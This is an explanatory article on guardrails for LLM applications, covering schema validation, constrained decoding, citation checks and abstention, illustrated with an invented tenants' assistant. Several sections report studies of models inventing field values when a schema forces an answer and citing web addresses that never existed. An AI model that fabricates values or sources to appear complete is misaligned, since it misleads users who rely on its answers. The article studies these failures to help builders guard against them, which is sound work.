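# Guardrails that check citations, enforce abstention and validate output in deployed LLM applications

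## What does a guardrail do in an LLM application?

A guardrail is a check that can pass, block, change or redirect the input or output of a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. An LLM application is the software around the model. It takes a user's question, assembles the full prompt, sends it to the model, and delivers the result to a person or another program. Guardrails are part of this software. Some check the user's message before it reaches the model. Others check whether the output has the required form, whether its citations are accurate, and whether the system should have answered at all.

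In an invented example, a housing charity puts an assistant on its website to answer tenants' questions from the charity's guidance pages. One page contains the sentence "A landlord must return the deposit within 21 days." Every output must have two labelled fields, one for the answer and one for the page it is based on, so that the website can show the tenant a link.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

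Without the guidance pages, an LLM would probably still answer a question about deposits, and the answer might well be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a strong open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Plausible but false statements like these are usually called hallucinations.

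OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* begins its explanation with pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to the statistics of a large text collection. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows recurring patterns, but birthdays follow none. Kalai and his co-authors prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text itself contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum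 and colleagues, 2026), reports that hallucination persists in leading models despite a range of effective mitigations.

Current figures support this, though they vary a good deal by model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall on difficult questions. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, gets 79% right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly and decline or only partly answer the rest. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses, so a model can score well on it by declining often.

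### Supplying the sources

The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model to answer from. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Software Testing* (2026) describes the method. Before any question arrives, an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the application stores the lists. When a tenant asks about a deposit, the application converts the question in the same way, finds the stored lists nearest to it, and copies the matching passages into the prompt. The model then has the 21-day sentence in its input and does not need to recall it.

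A model given retrieved passages can still answer incorrectly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools, contrary to their vendors' claims. The retrieved passages may be on topic but lack the needed fact, they may contradict each other, or the model may overlook something in the middle of a long prompt. Models also sometimes ignore a passage that conflicts with what they learned in training, according to earlier research cited in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026).

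Evidence is mixed on how often models invent answers to questions that the supplied documents do not cover. The tests in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) include questions about people and things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be an invention. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, invented answers to 40.9% of these questions with about 32,000 tokens of text in the prompt (a token is a word or part of one), and to 9.6% with 128,000. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found no inventions in 5,760 probes for facts missing from a synthetic reference book. Instead, outright refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% as the text approached the most a model could take in. The two studies used different models and documents, so neither study's rates will transfer to the tenants' assistant, and the charity would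 have to measure the assistant's rates itself.

### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside the model

The easiest way to prevent these faults is to tell the model in the prompt to always name the page, never go beyond the pages, and say so if the pages do not cover the question. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper on NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit, describes prompting as the most common way for developers to add their own rules. Shreya Rajpal, who created an early open-source guardrails package, said in a May 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, that using capital letters and exclamation marks in her prompts helped only up to a point. She wanted code to enforce the rules because a prompt could not guarantee that the model would follow them.

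Prompt instructions improve compliance but don't guarantee it. *Don't Say It! (2026)* measured how well models describe a word while avoiding certain other words. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, avoided the banned words 34.0% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the ban, and 91.2% of the time when the prompt spelled it out. Even with the instruction, roughly one output in eleven broke the ban.

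Compliance drops as the number of rules grows. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three format rules scattered through them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every rule in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The team kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight tries, so all were feasible. But the tasks were deliberately awkward, and the newest models (Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 among them) were not tested, so an application with one fixed, familiar format should do much better. Eliav tested five models with 10 to 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, none produced a single response that satisfied them all.

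A check in code does not depend on the model's cooperation. When the model has finished, a few lines of program look for the source field, and an output without one goes no further, whatever caused the omission. (Some systems constrain the model while it writes, so that it cannot produce the wrong form in the first place.)

A check that runs outside the model can still be unreliable. Many guardrails are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's output, and OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) warns that they share the vulnerabilities of the model they check. Xu and colleagues found that switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. Their format-checking programs returned the same result every time, and the researchers recommend using a program wherever one can perform the check.

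### Form, citations and abstention

The tenants' assistant can fail in ways that call for quite different checks. Here are four faulty outputs.

| Tenant's question | Model's output | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| When do I get my deposit back? | Answer: "Within 21 days." No source field. | The form is invalid: a required field is missing. |
| When do I get my deposit back? | Answer: "Within 21 days." Source: *Deposit Disputes Handbook*. | The citation is invalid: the search never retrieved such a document. |
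| When do I get my deposit back? | Answer: "Within 30 days." Source: the deposits page. | The citation lacks support: the page is real, but it gives 21 days. |
| May I sublet my spare room? | Answer: "Yes, with two weeks' notice." Source: the deposits page. | The system should have abstained: no page covers subletting. |

Checking form means comparing the output with a schema, a formal description of the fields and value types it must have. This check ignores whether the content is correct, so the first output in the table fails although its answer is right. Checking citations takes two tests. Citation validity requires that the cited document exists and was available to the system, which a program can look up. Citation support requires that the cited passage backs the claim, and checking this requires reading both. The "30 days" answer would pass the lookup.

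Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or the system's confidence is insufficient. A support check might also stop the subletting answer, since the deposits page does not back it. But that answer needs a different remedy from the "30 days" answer, which has a correct version that a second attempt may well produce. The charity's pages don't answer the subletting question, so another attempt only gives the model another chance to invent an answer.

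### Grounded and true

All of these checks compare an output with something the system already has: a schema, a list of retrieved documents, or the passages themselves. They don't check whether the output is true. An answer is grounded if the supplied sources support it, whether or not those sources are true.

Suppose the law changes to 14 days and nobody at the charity updates the page. The answer "within 21 days" is then grounded but false. If the new law was in the model's training data and the model answers "within 14 days", that answer is true but ungrounded. A perfect support check would pass the false answer and block the true one. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes the general point that an outside check can certify support, given agreed evidence, but nothing inside a model can certify factual truth in every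 case. The idea of testing for support predates current LLM applications. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, under which human annotators judge whether underlying sources support a model's output.

The distinction also clears up an ambiguity in the word "hallucination", which some people use for false statements and others for statements with no basis in the prompt or the training data. A vendor that promises to detect hallucinations in a RAG system usually means statements that the retrieved text doesn't support, so the charity is still responsible for the accuracy of its pages.

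### The word "guardrail", and content moderation

The word spread in this sense in 2023 through two pieces of software. PyPI's *Guardrails*, the early listing for Rajpal's package, describes a tool for specifying the structure and type of a model's outputs, and for validating and correcting them. The package was not mainly for blocking harmful content. NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023), and used the word more broadly. In *Right on Track*, NVIDIA's announcement, Cohen classed both filtering unwanted language and insisting on credible references as "safety guardrails". The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the research behind the concept is older than the label.

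Many people now associate "guardrail" with content moderation, the screening of text for harmful or forbidden material. *guardscope* (2026) lists Llama Guard, a model built for this screening, among the typical examples. Moderation and reliability checks can occupy the same place in an application, but they look for different things. "Within 30 days" contains nothing that a moderation filter would look for. Finding the error requires comparing the text with the deposits page, which a moderation filter doesn't do.

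### What can happen when a check runs

Any check that either passes or stops an output has four possible outcomes. For the support check on the tenants' assistant they are:

- **Correct pass:** "21 days", citing the deposits page, reaches the tenant.
- **Correct stop:** the check blocks "30 days".
- **False acceptance:** "30 days" gets through.
- **False rejection:** the check blocks a good answer, perhaps because the model wrote "three weeks" and the check failed to match it with "21 days".

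Engineers often call a false rejection a false positive and a false acceptance a false negative, because for them a "positive" is an alarm. Many checks produce a score and switch between accepting and rejecting at a threshold. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. OpenAI's guide seems to include an accidental example. An LLM judge scores replies from 1 to 5 for recommending particular breeds of cat or dog, and the application blocks any reply that scores 3 or more. The last test is a request for general advice for a new dog owner, and a comment in the code marks it as one that should pass. The reply scored 3, so the application blocked it. The guide doesn't print that reply, so it may have named breeds. If it didn't, this was a false rejection. Blocking only replies that score 4 or more would have avoided it, but would also let through every bad reply that scores 3.

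A guardrail's precision is the share of the outputs it stops that really were faulty. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are faulty before any check runs. When faults are rare, nearly everything the guardrail examines is good, so its false rejections can outnumber its correct stops. Published test results can obscure this effect. Rebedea and colleagues tested their fact-checking guardrail on a set in which half the answers lacked support by design, and it judged 80% of them correctly. A charity whose assistant errs once in fifty answers cannot work out the guardrail's precision in its own application from that figure.

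A guardrail can avoid all false acceptances by blocking every output, or all false rejections by passing every output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if the model can produce any string of text, a guardrail can avoid both kinds of error only when its rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right yes or no. Truth in general is not decidable. The theorem does not set a minimum average error rate, so a guardrail for an undecidable rule may still be accurate enough to be useful. Some of the rules in the tenants' assistant are decidable. For example, a short program can check whether any possible output contains the source field.

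## How can an output be forced into a valid form?

To get valid output, an application can either stop the model from writing anything that breaks the schema (constrained decoding) or check the finished output and ask the model to correct whatever failed. Many applications do both.

Suppose the charity's website starts showing deadlines in a coloured box, so every output now needs a third field with the number of days. The application asks for JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields inside braces:

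```
{"answer": "Within 21 days.", "page": "deposits", "days": 21}
```

The schema requires all three fields. `answer` must be text, `page` must be a name from a fixed list, and `days` must be a whole number.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one accordingly. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. A program called a grammar engine first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. At each step the engine sets the probability of every token the grammar doesn't allow next to zero. It then divides each remaining probability by their total, Z, so that they add to one again.

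Say the model has written everything up to `"days":` and gives these (invented) probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `21` | 45% | yes | 75% |
| `"` | 30% | no | 0% |
| `30` | 15% | yes | 25% |
| `within` | 10% | no | 0% |

Here Z is 60%. The model can no longer use a quotation mark to open a text value such as "21 days". But the wrong number became more likely along with the right one, because the grammar contains nothing about deposits.

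Masking can occasionally cause an error too. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model about to answer a maths question with "89,000". A JSON number can't contain a comma, so the engine blocks the comma, and the model may write 890000 instead.

The same researchers compared six engines on a collection of 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. Speeds varied a lot. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU, unconstrained generation took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token. Outlines took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, after 3 to 8 seconds of compiling. Guidance took 6 to 9 milliseconds, because it can fill in text that the grammar already determines, such as field names, without waiting for the model.

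Coverage was the bigger problem. The table shows results for two groups of GitHub schemas, one with 10 to 30 fields per schema and the other with 100 to 500. "Accepted" is the share of schemas that the engine processed without an error, and "valid" is the share for which the test output then complied with the schema.

| Engine | Small schemas: accepted | Small schemas: valid | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid |
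|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with an OpenAI model and the others with a very small Llama model, so the "valid" columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the engines clearly fail in different ways. OpenAI's rejected most schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines often timed out. XGrammar accepted most schemas but sometimes failed to enforce them. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, it let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, compared with one category for Guidance. An application that relied on such an engine alone would get no warning that an output was invalid. The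 figures date from January 2025 and the engines have probably improved, but the tenants' assistant, with its three simple fields, would have been an easy case even then.

### Validation after generation

The grammar may not include every rule in a schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its constrained decoding service, lists minimum and maximum values as unsupported. If a developer specifies a minimum of 100, Anthropic's software library removes the rule from the schema, adds it to the field's description for the model to read, and (in most versions) checks the finished output against the original schema. OpenAI's service supports minimums and maximums, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*. Some applications can't use constrained decoding at all, for example because they need Anthropic's built-in citations, which its API doesn't allow with a JSON schema.

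A validator for the tenants' assistant would run four checks in order:

1. **Parsing.** Can the program read the output as JSON at all? A missing brace fails here.
2. **Schema.** Are all the fields present, with the right types? `"days": "21 days"` fails, because the value is text.
3. **Range.** Is `days` between 1 and 365? `"days": 2100` fails.
4. **Cross-field rules.** Does the number in `days` also appear in `answer`? "Within 21 days" next to `"days": 30` fails.

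Constrained decoding usually handles the first two checks. The fourth check compares a number with the wording of a sentence, which is easy in ordinary code, but JSON schemas aren't designed to express it.

When a check fails, the application can send the model its own output along with the error, for example "`days` must be a whole number, but you wrote the text '21 days'". The model writes a new version, and the validator reruns every check. Applications normally cap the number of attempts, since each one takes time, costs money and may also fail.

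A model can act on a specific complaint about form much more easily than on a general request to find mistakes. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) tested the harder task by having a model review its own reasoning, with constrained decoding applied to the review. Accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. Twenty-three answers went from right to wrong and eleven from wrong to right, which is weak evidence of harm (p = .059). The result does suggest that a strict format won't make a model better at finding substantive errors.

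### Validators written by models

Developers increasingly have a model write the checking code. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. For each of 222 tasks, a model wrote a program to judge whether an agent had done the task correctly. The researchers then ran the program on solutions the model had not seen.

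The programs were too strict. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer when all 19 models worked in the same software environment, wrote programs that accepted 1,012 of 1,566 correct solutions, or 65%. They rejected 545 and gave no valid decision on the other nine. They also rejected 93% of the incorrect solutions. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had the best result in any environment. Its programs accepted an average of 76% of the correct solutions per task.

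Those figures cover much harder judgements than whether some JSON is valid. When GPT-6 Astra's programs had to check, for example, whether an agent had left a shop's order database in the right state, they accepted only 31% of correct solutions. They accepted 93% when they only had to check that an agent had called the right functions with the right values, which is the closest match to the tenants' assistant.

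About 93% of GPT-6 Astra's false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. One program, which had to identify three office items in a customer's order, rejected all nine correct solutions because its keyword list left out headphones. The models tested their programs before submitting them, but in the cases that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the tests either used only solutions that fit the faulty rule or never showed that any correct solution would pass.

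The charity's cross-field rule has a similar flaw. It would reject "within three weeks" next to `"days": 21`, because the number 21 doesn't appear in the sentence. No matter who wrote the code, the charity could find this flaw by running the validator on a few correct answers with different wording.

### What a valid output can still get wrong

If the deposits page gives 21 days, `{"answer": "Within 30 days.", "page": "deposits", "days": 30}` passes all four checks even though it is false. A schema guarantees that the website can display the output, but not that the number is right.

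*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how often valid output is also correct. The researchers gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the output with a checked answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid output about 99% of the time but got every field right only 47% of the time. The best model on ordinary text got 83.0% of individual values right. The best figure was 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting recordings, although the models received accurate transcripts of both. The scoring was harsh, because "United States" counted as wrong where the expected value was "American", and so did a correct list in the wrong order. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and they work for the maker of one of the ranked models. Even so, some errors were inventions,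 as when one model turned a "country music artist" into an "American country music artist" though the source gave no nationality.

The guarantee of form has exceptions as well. An output may reach its length limit and stop halfway, as in `{"answer": "Within 21 da`. Every token was legal, but the whole isn't valid JSON. The model may also refuse a request on safety grounds, and OpenAI and Anthropic both let such a refusal override the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic marks the response with a stop reason of "refusal". An application therefore has to check why the model stopped before it reads the output, even with constrained decoding. Anthropic also warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization and no error, so an application that looks for "Conversation topic 3" may receive "Conversation Topic 3".

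### Required fields and invented values

These exemptions don't help the tenant who asks about subletting. "Our pages don't cover this" is not a safety refusal, so the reply has to fit the schema, and the model must write a whole number of days even though the pages don't give one.

In the main experiment of *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), 13 models saw a social media post with its counts of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. They couldn't know this from what they saw, so any specific description was invented. Each model answered in prose, in JSON with required fields, and in JSON where every field also accepted either null (JSON's marker for an empty value) or "insufficient_evidence". Most of the figures below are based on 40 trials each.

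| Model | Prose | Required fields | Fields with a way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 0% | 58% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 100% | 60–100% |

*Share of outputs that contained invented reactions.*

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction every time the form required one, although it answered that it had no data when it could reply in prose. Haiku and Opus did better under required fields mainly because they explained the problem in prose instead of filling in the form. This was possible only because the schema was an instruction in the prompt. Constrained decoding would have prevented that reply, and even without it, an application that expects JSON would have treated the reply as a crash.

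The type of field mattered too. In a second experiment, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that had no transcript. In all 20 trials it invented a value for the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, but it never invented a customer quotation. The quotation field took free text, so the model could write "no quote available". Like a fixed list, a whole-number field such as `days` doesn't allow that kind of answer. In a smaller test with ten trials per model, telling the model not to infer people's feelings made no difference for four of six models when the fields were required. OpenAI's guide also warns that a model may hallucinate to satisfy the schema when the input is unrelated to it.

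The remedy is to put abstention into the schema. The charity could add a `status` field with two permitted values, "answered" and "insufficient_evidence", and let the other three fields be null. The subletting question then has a valid and honest output:

```
{"status": "insufficient_evidence", "answer": null, "page": null, "days": null}
```

A cross-field rule can require null values when the model declares the evidence insufficient, so that it can't give a number anyway. The fields should be null rather than absent, because an explicit null makes the output easier to interpret and OpenAI's service requires every field to be present. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, uses this distinction to separate inventions (a value where the correct entry is null) from omissions (a missing field where the source contains a value).

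Some models invent an answer even when the output format lets them abstain. In Usman's experiment, all nine open-weight models still invented reactions in most trials when every field allowed abstention. Usman then ran five of them under constrained decoding, with "insufficient_evidence" and null among the permitted values. In 200 trials, they never used either value for the three fields that described the reaction. They could produce "insufficient_evidence", because they used it 12 times for a less important field that rated how controversial the post was. Usman worked alone with synthetic posts, and newer models may behave differently. The charity should therefore ask its own model a few dozen questions that its pages don't answer, and count how often the status is right.

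### Does a required format harm reasoning?

People have argued since 2024 over whether strict formats make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by Tam and colleagues, compared free text with formats such as JSON and found that stricter formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. On classification tasks they could help, perhaps because a model that must choose from a list has fewer ways to go wrong. Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that the prompts and schemas were at fault. Geng and colleagues reran three of the disputed tasks with Kurt's prompts and a small Llama model. All four engines they tried did at least as well as unconstrained generation. On school maths problems, for example, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. (The Guidance project hosts their benchmark, and its engine came first.)

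Work from 2026 indicates that most of the accuracy loss from requesting structured output comes from the formatting instructions rather than the masking. A request for JSON adds these instructions to the prompt, and the engine may also block tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately on six open-weight models. The instructions lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the masking by 1.6. Three of the four commercial models tested lost no accuracy on average from the instructions.

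Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking can't hurt if everything else stays the same. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of these by that step's Z, so if the correct answer fits the schema, then

P(correct answer, with masking) = P(correct answer, without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

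No Z can be more than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the prompt and any prior reasoning are identical, and it counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. The "89,000" case is consistent with the proof because, without masking, the comma would already have made the answer wrong. In experiments on eleven open-weight models, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from adding to the schema facts about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

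Asking for a demanding schema in the prompt can still reduce accuracy a lot. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve hard maths problems inside a long JSON form, with fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached its length limit before it had finished. Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Haiku, probably because Fan's form was much longer. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and a longer limit didn't help it. When Fan asked it for valid JSON without the long form, it scored 51% in a single run, compared with 60% for free text. The risk is greatest for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the danger that models under 3 billion parameters will give a wrong answer that still fits the schema.

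In Fan's tests, letting the model reason in free text before filling in the form recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. A simpler version puts a "reasoning" field at the top of the schema, though the model then has to reason inside the JSON. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The tenants' assistant mostly copies a number from a page, so the format should do little harm. Reasoning first would help more if a tenant gave a moving-out date and asked whether the landlord was already late.

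## How does a system check that a cited source exists?

A system that answers only from a fixed set of documents can check a citation by looking it up in that set, and can also prevent invalid citations from being written. A system that cites the open web or the research literature has no complete list to check against, so it misses some invented sources and rejects some real ones.

### Closed collections

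The tenants' assistant draws on a closed collection, the charity's own pages. The simplest way to check its citations is to number the passages. The application puts, say, four retrieved passages in the prompt, labels them 1 to 4, and asks the model to write the matching number after each claim. A few lines of code turn "2" into a link to the deposits page. If the model writes "7", which matches no passage, the application can stop the output. The model never writes a web address, so it can't get one wrong.

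Constrained decoding can prevent the model from citing a page that doesn't exist. If the schema lists the permitted values for `page`, the grammar engine blocks all others. The list should contain only the pages that the search returned for this question. If it contained every page on the site, the model could cite a page that the search had not returned, and the citation would be invalid even though the page exists. The list also needs a null option for questions that no page answers.

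A program can check a quotation in a similar way, by searching the page for the sentence the model wrote out. The program should ignore differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks, or it will reject accurate quotations. It shouldn't ignore much more, because "within 31 days" differs from "within 21 days" by a single character. A safer method is to have the model give only the position of the sentence and let software copy the words, so that the tenant sees exactly what the charity wrote.

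A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong passage. If the model writes "3" where it should have written "2", the lookup succeeds, and only checking whether the passage supports the claim could catch the mistake.

### Anthropic's Citations feature

Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes a commercial version of the copying method. A developer attaches documents to a request and turns citations on for all of them or none. The service then divides each document into chunks, the smallest units the model can cite. It splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. A developer who wants different units, such as paragraphs or list entries, can supply the text in blocks, which the service does not split further.

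While the model writes its answer, it also writes citations in an internal format. The service converts each one into a location and the text found there. The kind of location depends on the document: character positions for plain text, page numbers for PDFs, and block positions for a developer's own blocks. Suppose the deposits page were a plain text document that reads "Keep your receipt. A landlord must return the deposit within 21 days." Part of the response might look like this:

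```
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "within 21 days",
  "citations": [{
    "type": "char_location",
    "cited_text": "A landlord must return the deposit within 21 days.",
    "document_index": 0,
    "document_title": "Deposits",
    "start_char_index": 19,
    "end_char_index": 69
  }]
}
```

Characters, blocks and documents are numbered from 0, so the second sentence starts at character 19. The end position is exclusive, so the sentence's last character is number 68. Pages are numbered from 1, but their end position is also exclusive. A passage on page 5 has a start of 5 and an end of 6, and an application that displayed "pages 5–6" would cite one page too many. Document numbering continues through the whole conversation, so a document attached to a follow-up question doesn't reuse the number 0.

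Because the service extracts `cited_text` from the document, the model cannot misquote it. The documentation doesn't explicitly say that every pointer is valid, though this follows naturally from the design. An application that needs certainty can compare `cited_text` with the characters between the two positions, which takes one line of code for plain text. Developers also don't pay for the extracted text as output tokens.

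The service doesn't guarantee that a citation will be there at all. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who wants several values from a document, each with its source. The API guarantees neither a value nor a citation for each field, and the developer's code has to check for both. Asking for JSON makes things worse. A request with a prompt such as "Return only a JSON object" succeeds, but the response may contain few citations or none. The recommended method is to have the model write one line per field, as in `days: 21`. The developer's code then does the rest:

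1. It joins the pieces of text into lines and attaches each piece's citations to the line it belongs to.
2. It splits each line at the first colon into a field name and a value.
3. It skips lines that have no colon or an unknown field name.
4. It checks that every field has a value and at least one citation.

The API doesn't combine citations with a JSON schema, so the charity has to choose between them. A schema guarantees the output's format and limits the page name to a list. Citations provide exact quotations, but in a looser format that the charity's own code must parse and validate. The page name is probably enough for short answers from a few dozen pages. Exact quotations matter more when the source is a forty-page tenancy agreement.

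The model can use a document's title and optional context field but can't cite them. If the charity recorded "last reviewed March 2024" in the context field, the model could mention the date but not cite the field as its source. It also can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

### Web addresses

Suppose the charity now lets the assistant search the web for local council rules. The model might cite a page that the search returned, or it might make up a plausible address for a page that has never existed, such as the council's domain followed by "/housing/deposits".

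*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often this happens on two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and its creators had already collected answers from 23 systems. The researchers analysed ten of these systems, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses for DRBench, although its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. The researchers ran three models on it and collected 168,021 addresses. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

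The researchers first requested the page at each address and counted the address as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. They made an exception for error 403, which usually means that a site blocks automated visitors. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, which showed that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

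| System (DRBench) | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, 3% to 13% of addresses were hallucinated. About two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked, as one would expect from a system that searches but uses a slightly outdated index. None of the dead links among GPT-4o's 387 addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the model wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues couldn't confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

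Longer reports didn't have better citations. Gemini's deep research agent, which combines the results of many searches into a long report, cited 113 web addresses per task and had the highest hallucination rate.

On ExpertQA, 8.2% of the addresses were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Many of the dead addresses were probably stale search results rather than the model's inventions, because the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers.

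The archive test can undercount or overcount hallucinated addresses. The researchers call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out the blocked addresses. But the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, so the test counts a real page as hallucinated if it disappeared before anyone archived it. This may affect the websites of councils and small charities more than those of newspapers.

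### Letting the model check its own links

The team released its test as urlhealth, an 83-line program. It labels each address as live, dead (a 404 "not found" error, but an archived copy exists), likely hallucinated (a 404 error and no archived copy), or unknown. In an experiment with 435 of the ExpertQA questions, three models could call urlhealth while preparing their answers and replace any address that failed. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

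These are large improvements, but the "under 1%" figure seems slightly too low. It doesn't fit a separate breakdown in the same paper, which lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated. The method also needs a capable model. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

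The failure rates above exclude addresses labelled "unknown", which made up 10% of Gemini's addresses and about 20% of those from each of the other two models. Most are pages behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors, including the large academic publishers. The researchers opened 600 unknown addresses from an earlier run in a full browser. Of these, 32% were live, 57% led to a block page or paywall on a working site, and 11% were dead. If those shares held in the correction experiment, between 1.1% and 2.2% of each model's addresses would be dead but not counted in the failure rates.

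Rao and colleagues count blocked pages as accessible, so they describe 89% of the unknown addresses as live or blocked. But a block page shows only that the site exists, because a publisher's server may well reject automated requests for real and invented articles alike. The label "live" is also unreliable, because some sites return a "page not found" message with the status code of a normal page. An application should therefore treat "unknown" as a separate result, not as a pass.

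An application that does its own searching can do better by keeping a list of the pages it opens for each answer and allowing citations only to those. WebGPT, an OpenAI research system from 2021, collected its references this way and so couldn't invent an address. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI Deep Research's low rate may have the same cause, and they recommend the restriction for future systems. The restriction also ensures that the system opened every page it cites, which urlhealth can't test because an address may be live even if the system never opened it.

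### References without an address

A research assistant often cites a work by its authors, title, venue and year. There may be no link to follow, and a single detail of the reference can be wrong. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark for programs that check such references. It has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are correct and 1,490 contain one of 14 types of error. Most of the faulty entries are real references that the researchers altered, but 108 come from documented cases.

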